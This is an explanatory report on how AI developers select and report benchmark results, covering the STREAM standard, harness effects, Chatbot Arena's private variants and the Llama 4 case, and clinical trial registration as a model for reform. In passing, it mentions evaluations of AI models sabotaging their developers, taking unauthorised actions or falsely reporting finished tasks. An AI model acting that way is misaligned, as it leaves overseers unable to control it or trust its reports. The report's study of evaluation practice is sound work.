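| Results (3 items) | A mean, maximum or other suitable score; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other test conditions, or a statement that there were none | One good or bad run can mislead, and so can one convenient setting |
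| Comparison (5 items) | If people took the test: who they were and how the testers found them; how they scored and how their test differed; their time, tools and incentives. If nobody did: the reason, and what readers should compare the score with instead | Expert scores show whether the model has reached a worrying level |
| Interpretation (5 items) | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; which results would have changed it, and whether the developer recorded this in advance; how performance may improve in the near future; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreement about them | A company can fit its conclusion to the results after seeing them |

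A report earns one point for each item it fully satisfies and half a point for each item where it meets only a stated minimum. The information must be in the report itself, so a link to the benchmark's original paper earns no points. Developers may withhold details that would help an attacker, as long as they give them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

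STREAM is a voluntary standard that codifies only reporting. It doesn't specify which tests to run or what settings to use, so a report can earn full marks for describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. It also only partly guards against selective reporting, because it applies mainly to the tests a developer chose to describe. None of its 28 items requires a complete list of the tests the company ran. The item on evidence recorded in advance comes closest, because if a company has told an outsider which results would raise its estimate of the risk, it can't quietly omit those results.

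### What three detailed reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three of the most detailed model reports available in spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were written before the standard existed. Of the 23 items counted, eight were fully present somewhere in the three reports, another eight were only partly present, and seven were absent from all three.

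Individual tests met fewer items than these totals suggest. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. The missing items included a sample question, full details of elicitation and a statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

Some omissions could change how dangerous a reader thinks a model is. All three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, on which both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation that developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct option. On that version, SecureBio found that o3 scored 44% and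 o1 35%. Both sets of figures were genuine, but the choice of answer format determined whether they showed a nine-point rise in a dangerous skill or no rise. The easier format may have been unable to register the improvement. OpenAI didn't ignore a standard, since SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out.

Unlike the other two companies, Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its virology result, but it left out the scores of human experts. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see only that it did somewhat better than those models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published sources. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. Even so,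 finding that a model is about as good as an expert calls for different precautions than finding that it is somewhat better than the developer's last model.

Anthropic's report referred to a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but didn't show any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an attack.

The study covered only three reports from one season, and its three scorers, who had all helped to write STREAM, had to use judgement. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately before all three settled disagreements, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. They picked unusually detailed reports, so the average report that spring was probably worse. Developers may also have had good reasons for some omissions, since elicitation methods can be commercially valuable or useful to attackers.

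Their impression was that model reports had become more detailed over time, but not all later reports have followed that trend. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a 2026 review which found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, and that this appeared to be specific to Anthropic. Training data is contaminated when it includes test questions or answers, so a model's scores are harder to trust when its developer discloses less about contamination. In 2025, Anthropic had favoured a legal duty to disclose, partly to prevent companies from cutting back their disclosures in this way.

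### Missing settings and missing outsiders

The same gaps appear across the public record. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It checks whether each result came with the minimum needed to run the test again. For a simple test, this meant the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests in which the model acts over many steps, it also meant the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method.

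Developers disclosed fewer settings than third parties did. In the 180 cases where both had reported on the same model and benchmark, the third parties' entries contained on average 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries contained none. These figures describe what reached the database, so a setting that a company mentioned only in a footnote may count as missing. Omitting the temperature rarely changes the meaning of a multiple-choice score, but omitting the harness can make a programming score impossible to interpret.

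Outsiders seldom check a result. Ghosh and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several parties had reported results, scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs. In a narrower set of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, scores differed by that much in 94 (51.9%). Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks that test models as agents. But a database of public results can't include the private tests that companies use to support many of their claims about biological or cyber risk.

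Outside evaluators could fill that gap if developers let them see enough and publish freely. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how limited their access and independence were in December 2025. Most could only send questions to a model and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can. A few government institutes had seen more, including internal documents and records of models' reasoning. Evaluators usually worked under individual, confidential contracts, and developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Most assessments covered one version of a model at one moment, and companies often updated their systems without asking the evaluators to test them again.

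An outside test under such terms is still partly chosen by the developer. Even if the evaluator is honest and skilled, the company can decide whether to allow the test and whether to disclose it. Evaluators who depend on a company for access, and sometimes for money, also have reason to avoid conflict with it. There were better examples by the end of 2025. METR had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had assessed each other's systems.

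### Whether the published scores are true

None of this means that developers make up their numbers. The research group Epoch AI compared developers' figures with results from its own tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. It used the best model from each of eight developers for which it had an independent result.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
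|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences between the reported scores and Epoch's was statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed. The other seven scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, which is about the size of the error in that average. For a single model, the check could miss an exaggeration of 4 to 6 points. But large exaggerations were not the norm, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

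Companies have good reason to report GPQA Diamond scores honestly, because outsiders have access to the questions, many organisations run them, and a false score would soon embarrass the company. Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's private weapons questions, so the result doesn't establish that scores on private danger tests are equally reliable. It does give readers less reason to suspect the figures themselves. A company can change a reader's impression a good deal by choosing among true results, as the two versions of the virology test illustrate, and it has little reason to risk a lie that others can catch.

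A rule against false statements would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved. The evidence for selection is indirect, because none of these studies observed a company discarding a bad result. They show that companies have wide freedom to choose, that they differ greatly in what they report, and that there is hardly any way to check what they left out.

### How much the harness changes a score

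Even when two developers report the same benchmark, their scores may not be comparable. Epoch AI found that four public software packages for running GPQA Diamond gave the model different instructions and had different default temperatures. When Epoch varied these settings for one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, though chance could explain that spread because the benchmark has only 198 questions.

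Tests of models as agents are much more sensitive. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a real software repository and a description of a fault, and must change the code to pass a set of tests. Switching the harness alone changed the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Differences this large can easily reverse the order of two close rivals. On tau-bench, in which a second model plays the user, the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between scores with its own interface and scores with the standard one.

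Developers also differ in which tasks they leave out, but this has little effect on scores. The full test has 500 tasks, but OpenAI ran 477 of them for GPT-5 and Anthropic ran 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, because some didn't work reliably on their computers. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for the same reason, and its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-5 Mini would have scored 59.8% without those tasks, compared with 59.9% with them. The harness matters more, so a protocol that specified only the tasks would leave the more important difference in place.

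SWE-bench's main leaderboard accepts any system, but on its "Bash Only" leaderboard every model runs in the same minimal harness, with no special tools. Differences in score on that board therefore fairly clearly come from the models, though each model is tested with simpler tools than its customers have.

Fixed harnesses also become outdated. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its harness, test environment and limits on how much text a model could use. Scores rose significantly, although the models hadn't changed. Epoch gave the new version its own number, reran key models and removed the old scores from its default graph. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, and recommended a successor. OpenAI had published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024,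 so by its own account the benchmark lasted about eighteen months.

### Comparing models and finding their limits

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains why no single harness suits every purpose. A controlled comparison tests whether one system outperforms another with the same tasks, scoring and budget. Strong elicitation tests the most that one system can plausibly do, so the evaluator gives it the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have. A test of a model's safeguards needs the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount.

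Suppose model A scores 50 on a hacking test with a plain shared harness and 55 with the best harness for it, while model B scores 40 and 60. A ranks first in the controlled comparison, which is a fair result for people who will use the plain harness, but an attacker with time to build better software would choose B. If a regulator requires stronger protections at a score of 58, B reaches that threshold only when tested with its best harness.

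This can happen because models benefit from different features of the software that runs them, called the harness. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its long cyber tests when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model kept the relevant information. A shared harness without this feature would understate GPT-5.5's abilities but might not affect the score of a model that can't use the feature. Scores also depend on the budget of tokens, the units of text that models process. In one cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still climbing at the highest limit. A fixed budget would have produced comparable scores, but they would have been far below the best the models could achieve.

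OpenAI has an interest in the choice of harness, because a company's models may well do best in software built with them in mind. It suggests its own open-source Codex program as one possible shared harness for programming tests, and it has asked outside evaluators to use Codex as a minimum when they test OpenAI's models. But Epoch AI, which doesn't develop such models, makes much the same distinction as OpenAI. It considers a standard harness usually sufficient for comparing models, and leading commercial products necessary for assessing the frontier of capability. It adds that tailoring the harness to each model risks tuning it to the test.

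One compromise is to choose several standard harnesses in advance and run every model on all of them, which OpenAI allows for in controlled comparisons. An evaluator could then use each model's best score. In a test of useful skills, this would favour lucky results, though about equally for every model. In a test of danger, the highest score is usually the right one to use, because an attacker needs only one harness that works. The tests would still underestimate a model that needs something none of the harnesses offers.

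The proposal to run release tests on both a standard setup and the company's own could serve both purposes, but no rule can easily make a company try its hardest. A company advertising its model's programming skill will work to get the highest score. On a test of help with biological weapons, a low score is more convenient, and the company can get one with a few days of half-hearted prompting, without saying anything false. No report in the comparison by Reed and colleagues gave full details of elicitation, so an outsider couldn't have known whether a low score was due to a weak model or a lack of effort in testing it.

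## Chatbot Arena: a shared test with private submissions

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare the answers of two language models without knowing which models wrote them. Visitors write the tasks and judge the results, and one operator runs every model, so a developer can't pick an easy test or a convenient scoring method. The site opened in April 2023 and became one of the most cited rankings of AI models. But developers could still choose which of their models' results counted, and by 2025 this had brought selection back into the shared test.

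### From votes to scores

A visitor types any prompt and gets side-by-side answers from two models that the site picks. The visitor may continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes, according to the founders' paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The founders chose this design partly because fixed sets of questions leak into training data. Visitors bring new questions every day, so no committee has to write them.

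Ranking models by their number of wins would be unfair to those that mostly met strong opponents, so the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a score. The gap between two scores predicts how often one competitor beats the other. On the site's scale, which comes from chess ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400)).

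Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, loses 32 and ties 8. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site, explains in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. A's share is therefore 64%. The gap that predicts 64% is 400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or 100 points. If B has the same record against a third model, C, then A is 200 points above C. The formula predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if nobody has compared the two directly. Real records aren't this consistent, so the software looks for the set of scores that makes all the recorded votes most likely.

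Every score also contains some luck. The standard error of the gap between two equal models' scores is about 35 points after 100 votes between them, and about 6 after 3,000.

### Private tests under codenames

The site let companies test unreleased models under codenames, receive the results privately and choose whether to publish them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how companies used this option, with data on 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers. To identify the codenamed models, they collected comparisons from the site from January to March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. They counted 27 private models from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had 10, Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic laboratories had none.

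These counts are estimates, since a model can misidentify its maker. The three months also included Meta's preparations for a launch. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study because one of their models seemed to appear in too few battles.

They also tested what a company gains from entering twice. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

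The operators, by then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. They are right, but a company that may publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is about twice its standard error, so those versions probably did differ in their appeal to voters.

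The two sides disagreed more sharply about how much a developer gains by submitting many entries. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had simply chosen how widely the simulated scores would vary. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) supports the lower figure. It estimates that picking the best of 27 entries adds 10 points when each has 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch, but 56 points in a small sample of 4,676 battles.

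Lucky votes therefore give a company with dozens of entries about 10 extra points, enough to reorder close rivals but not to lift a mediocre model to the top. A company gains much more if its variants really differ. LMArena welcomes this, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the company releases the winning model and its customers want what voters prefer. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't show whether Meta had published the highest of its 27.

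### Unequal shares of battles and data

Companies whose models appear more often also collect more of the visitors' questions, which they can use in training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for a Reka model was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

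Access to the questions helps because some are asked again. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their final training data came from the site. They compared each version with one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, which uses 500 difficult prompts from the site and an AI model as the judge.

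| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training more than doubled the win rate but did not improve general knowledge, as one would expect from training to the test. LMArena pointed out that no human voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's. But a correlation across ordinary models doesn't guarantee that a gain from special training would carry over to human voters, so the table probably overstates how reliably a company could improve its rank this way.

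The site also retired models unevenly. It had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired, and it had dropped a larger share of open models than of closed ones. Meanwhile, the mix of questions changed, with Russian prompts growing from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model keeps the score it earned on the old mix, so that score goes out of date even though visitors add new questions every day.

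### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a version of its Maverick model ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users soon noticed that the public version lacked the ranked one's expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The ranked version was a different model, which LMArena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made this clearer.

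Meta used the ranked version's genuine score to advertise the public version, which was a different model. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the ranked version's battles (The Decoder, 2025) and added the public version to the site, where it came 32nd. A ten-point difference due to luck can hardly explain a fall of thirty places.

Meta had partly disclosed this. Its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", and the model's name on the leaderboard ended in "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the site's rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions. But nothing on the leaderboard indicated that the result didn't apply to the model readers could download. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama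 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

### How the rules changed

LMArena denied having an unstated policy that favoured large companies. It wrote that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants. The policy had not yet spelled this out, so small developers could easily have missed that it was allowed.

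Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations. The operators, who have since become a company called Arena, adopted them only in part, judging by their policy dated April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit beyond the site's capacity |
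| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No quota, and Arena reserves the right to retire models |
| Show models in the battles that reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances for public models, with exceptions; the calculation of scores corrects for unequal exposure |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena focused instead on the score that readers eventually see. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model that was tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. New votes remove the luck from a chosen result, but only gradually if the private votes stay in the total. If a model gained 10 points by luck over 3,000 private votes, it would still have about 5 of those points after 3,000 new votes.

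Other rules deal with what Meta did. To get a leaderboard score before a model's general release, a company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks, and must keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and still allows several private variants.

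A company can therefore no longer drop a bad score for a released model, but it can still test thirty candidates privately and release the one voters like best. Readers don't learn how many candidates the company tested.

Arena has had little trouble keeping the test current, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists frequent repairs to the method. In May 2026, for example, Arena found that voters in one kind of battle favoured the answer on the left, and it corrected the scores for this bias. In September it changed a measure of how well models respond to correction, because the old formula gave no credit to a model that made no mistakes. It said it would recalculate earlier scores. One operator that holds all the data can revise a shared test within weeks and keep old and new results comparable. Chatbot Arena's main problems were in its rules about entries and disclosure, and those rules don't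 become obsolete when models improve.

Those rules matter more now that the site measures more than popularity. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which ranks models by how often they take unauthorised actions or falsely report finishing a task. Customers may read a good rank as evidence of safety.

### Who could enforce a stricter rule

Meta's conduct in 2025 suggests that a clear rule would have had some effect. The company labelled its model truthfully and used a gap in the policy. To do the same under a rule that the ranked model must be the released one, Meta would have had to claim falsely that the two were the same. Users would have caught this within days, because anyone can download Llama 4 and compare. A breach is harder to detect with closed models because outsiders can reach them only through the company's servers, and LMSYS warned as early as 2023 that such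 models can change without notice.

The site's operator could easily enforce a limit on private entries, since it knows which company submitted each codenamed model. Companies could partly get round the limit by trying fifty versions on ArenaHard or on their own paid raters and entering only the winner. They would no longer gain from lucky votes, but they could still gain by tuning a model to voters' tastes. Printing the number of private variants next to each score would take almost no effort and would help readers judge how much selection to allow for. At present, readers depend for this information on outsiders who collect battles and ask anonymous models who made them.

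Only the operator could impose any of this in 2025, and its one real sanction is to remove a model from the leaderboard. The changelog, which runs to October 2026, lists no removals because a released model differed from the tested one, although Arena records retirements elsewhere. Arena also has reasons to be lenient. Developers supply the models that attract visitors to the site, and *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a note by the investment research firm Sacra, reports that the companies Arena ranks also pay it for private evaluations. The note counts more than 300 tests before release. A duty to publish every result would make that service less attractive to these customers. A body that doesn't sell tests to the companies it ranks could more easily impose a public register of entries, like those used for clinical trials.

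## Registration of clinical trials

Medicine has had a public register of this kind for more than twenty years. In a clinical trial, researchers give patients different treatments, or a treatment and a placebo, and compare the outcomes. The sponsor, often the drug's maker or a public institute, designs the trial and reports the result. A sponsor that sells the drug therefore has much the same freedom and temptation as an AI developer testing its own model.

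A heart trial may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes. The primary outcome is the one the trial is mainly designed to test. Before trials were registered, a sponsor could see all the results before choosing the primary outcome. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit on any one outcome. With ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is 22%, and with twenty it is 40%. A sponsor could also combine several outcomes into one that made the drug look better, or leave the whole trial unpublished.

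*Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes two scandals that drew attention to the problem of suppressed trial results. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics also accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that painkillers such as rofecoxib raised the risk of heart disease.

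### What sponsors must declare

A 1997 US law created the register ClinicalTrials.gov for trials of treatments for serious diseases, but seven years later registers still held only a small share of all trials. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced a stricter rule in *Clinical Trial Registration*. Its 11 member journals, including The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, would consider a trial for publication only if the sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after July 1, 2005, and sponsors of trials already under way had until September 13, 2005 to register them. Each entry had to state the treatment, the comparison, the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, the target number of patients and the source of funds. The editors exempted early trials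 that study major toxicity or how the body processes a drug.

Some companies met the registration requirement in form only. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) reported that certain entries gave the drug's name as "investigational drug". The editors adopted the World Health Organization's list of 20 items and said they would treat an entry with missing or uninformative fields as inadequate. The list asks when the researchers will measure each outcome, for example "blood pressure at 12 months", so a sponsor that measures blood pressure at three, six and twelve months can't quietly report only the best of the three.

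Journals can only refuse to publish a paper, which doesn't deter a company that wants to hide a trial's results. The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 added a duty to report results. According to *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, sponsors must register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and post results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The results must include the secondary outcomes and all serious adverse events. According to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, the duty to report results at first applied only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already approved every product in the trial. A company could therefore still withhold the results for a drug that failed and never reached the market.

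The US government closed this gap with the final rule, NIH's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016). The rule extended the duty to unapproved products, and JD Supra reported that sponsors had until April 18, 2017 to comply. FDA Law Blog's *FDAAA Asked & NIH Answered* explains that sponsors must also submit the full protocol and statistical analysis plan, which go online with the results. Readers can then check the analysis against the plan.

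### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares trials from before and after registration. It covers large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. The 55 that qualified each had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year, tested a drug or dietary supplement in adults, and had a primary outcome related to cardiovascular risk, disease or death. Researchers publish about nine in ten trials of this size, so unpublished trials could hardly distort the comparison.

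| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Paper identifies a primary outcome | 23 | 25 |
| Comparison with a placebo | 18 | 16 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |

If nothing had changed, a difference in success rates this large would arise by chance about once in 2,000 comparisons. The later trials' other results suggest how selecting the primary outcome could have produced it. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to call that measure primary, almost half of the later trials could have reported a success, not far below the rate before 2000.

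### Other explanations for the fall

Kaplan and Irvin examined several other explanations for the fall, and they don't claim that registration caused it. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed, so the fall isn't explained by a shift towards comparisons with effective older drugs, which are harder to beat. A loss of company money doesn't explain it either, because companies gave funds or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which would tend to make results more positive. They argue that a shortage of promising new drugs is also an unlikely explanation, because the FDA had already approved all the treatments tested.

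They have a weaker answer to the objection that ordinary care had improved. Patients in later trials were already getting better heart treatment, so a new drug had less to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had started most of the earlier ones themselves.

Differences in the outcomes measured explain little of the fall in the success rate. About half of the early trials listed in the paper had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which is easier to improve than survival, as did only four of the later ones. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, seven of 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with one of 21 later ones. The treatments also changed. At least eight of the later trials tested hormones, vitamins or omega-3 fats, and none found a benefit. Without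 those eight, the later success rate is still only two in 17.

The dates are a bigger problem for the registration explanation. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its registry entry predated publication, which doesn't prove that the researchers had named their primary outcome before seeing any data. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000. Thirteen were published before 2005, so the journals' rule can't have caused their results, although the institute had adopted registration early.

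Large trials also often find no benefit for reasons that have nothing to do with registration. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials, of which only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Their results tended to be less favourable than those of earlier, smaller trials. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* looked at 35 fertility trials in four leading journals. The share without a significant result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, long after the journals had made registration compulsory. The share with at least 700 participants also rose, from 20% to 83%. Only five of the trials are from the first period, so the rise in null results may be chance.

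Registration probably accounts for part of the fall in positive results among the heart trials, but a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials can't show how much. The 12 later trials with a benefit on another measure show that free choice of outcome could produce a gap of about this size, but not that researchers before 2000 used their freedom that way.

### How well sponsors and journals follow the rules

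Declaring an outcome in advance restrains a sponsor only if someone compares the declaration with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in autumn 2015. They compared each paper with the protocol or register entry from before the trial began. If a paper disclosed a change of outcome, they counted it as correct.

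Even by this lenient standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the declared primary outcomes but only 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without labelling them as new. In 13 trials, the paper left out at least one declared primary outcome altogether.

Not all of this switching helps the sponsor. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. In the eight studies that checked the direction of the changes, switching favoured significant results in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was an underestimate, because they often couldn't see every outcome the researchers had measured.

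The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The New England Journal of Medicine and the Journal of the American Medical Association, whose editors had both signed the 2004 statement, rejected every letter. The New England Journal replied that it uses its own judgement about which outcomes to report. The editors' statements of 2004 and 2005 had made registration a condition of publication, but did not commit anyone to check the finished paper against its registry entry. The COMPare team took between one and seven hours per trial to do this check, which is little compared with the work of running a trial.

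Many sponsors also post their results late or never. DeVito and co-authors reported in 2020 that of 4,209 trials due to post results under the US rules, 41% had done so within the one-year deadline and 64% had done so at all. In the most recent count, by the FDA (2026), 29.6% of the trials very likely required to post results had none on ClinicalTrials.gov. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of trial, so it is hard to tell how much compliance has improved. On March 30, 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials.

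Sponsors had little reason to fear penalties before the FDA's reminders. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a note on the reminders by the law firm McDermott, counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines.

Still, even a weakly enforced duty seems to achieve something. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, about 90% of the universities' overdue and completed trials had no results in the register. The study counted only four of the missing trials as subject to the US law, though a court ruling that February had extended the law to older trials, which probably raised the number. The comparison with the FDA's 29.6% is rough, because universities differ from drug companies and often publish elsewhere. In *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California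 universities*, for example, only 46% of 1,091 trials had results in the register, but 81% had made results public in some form within five years. Only 64% of the trials had been registered in advance, although all finished between 2014 and 2017.

### Fixing the moment of choice

Registration rules still let the sponsor choose the dose, the comparison, the outcomes and the number of patients. They only require the sponsor to make these choices before it knows which ones will make the drug look good, and then to report what it found.

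Like a duty to report, a rule of this kind goes out of date slowly because it contains no test. Regulators and editors have revised the rules mainly to cover more trials and require more disclosure. A later ICMJE *Update on Trials Registration* widened the journals' definition of a trial from July 2008, and the final rule added unapproved products. Neither change replaced an obsolete test. In the earlier model, where a fixed test loses accuracy every month, the rate of loss for this kind of rule is close to zero.

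Outsiders can also use the register to see how many trials there are. Withholding bad results works best when outsiders can't tell whether a test took place, as in Dye's model of companies and shareholders. Once a sponsor has registered a trial, they can see if its results are missing. The FDA could write to the people behind 3,000 trials because those people had registered the trials themselves, and Goldacre and colleagues could detect switched outcomes because they could compare the reported outcomes with an earlier declaration. A sponsor can still break the rules, but outsiders can detect it from public documents in a few hours.

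Registration does much less to make results comparable. Two companies with rival heart drugs can follow every rule and still register different outcomes, doses and lengths of treatment. *Second thoughts on the final rule* points out that pooling results from the register requires the same types of data in the same format, as well as a duty to report.

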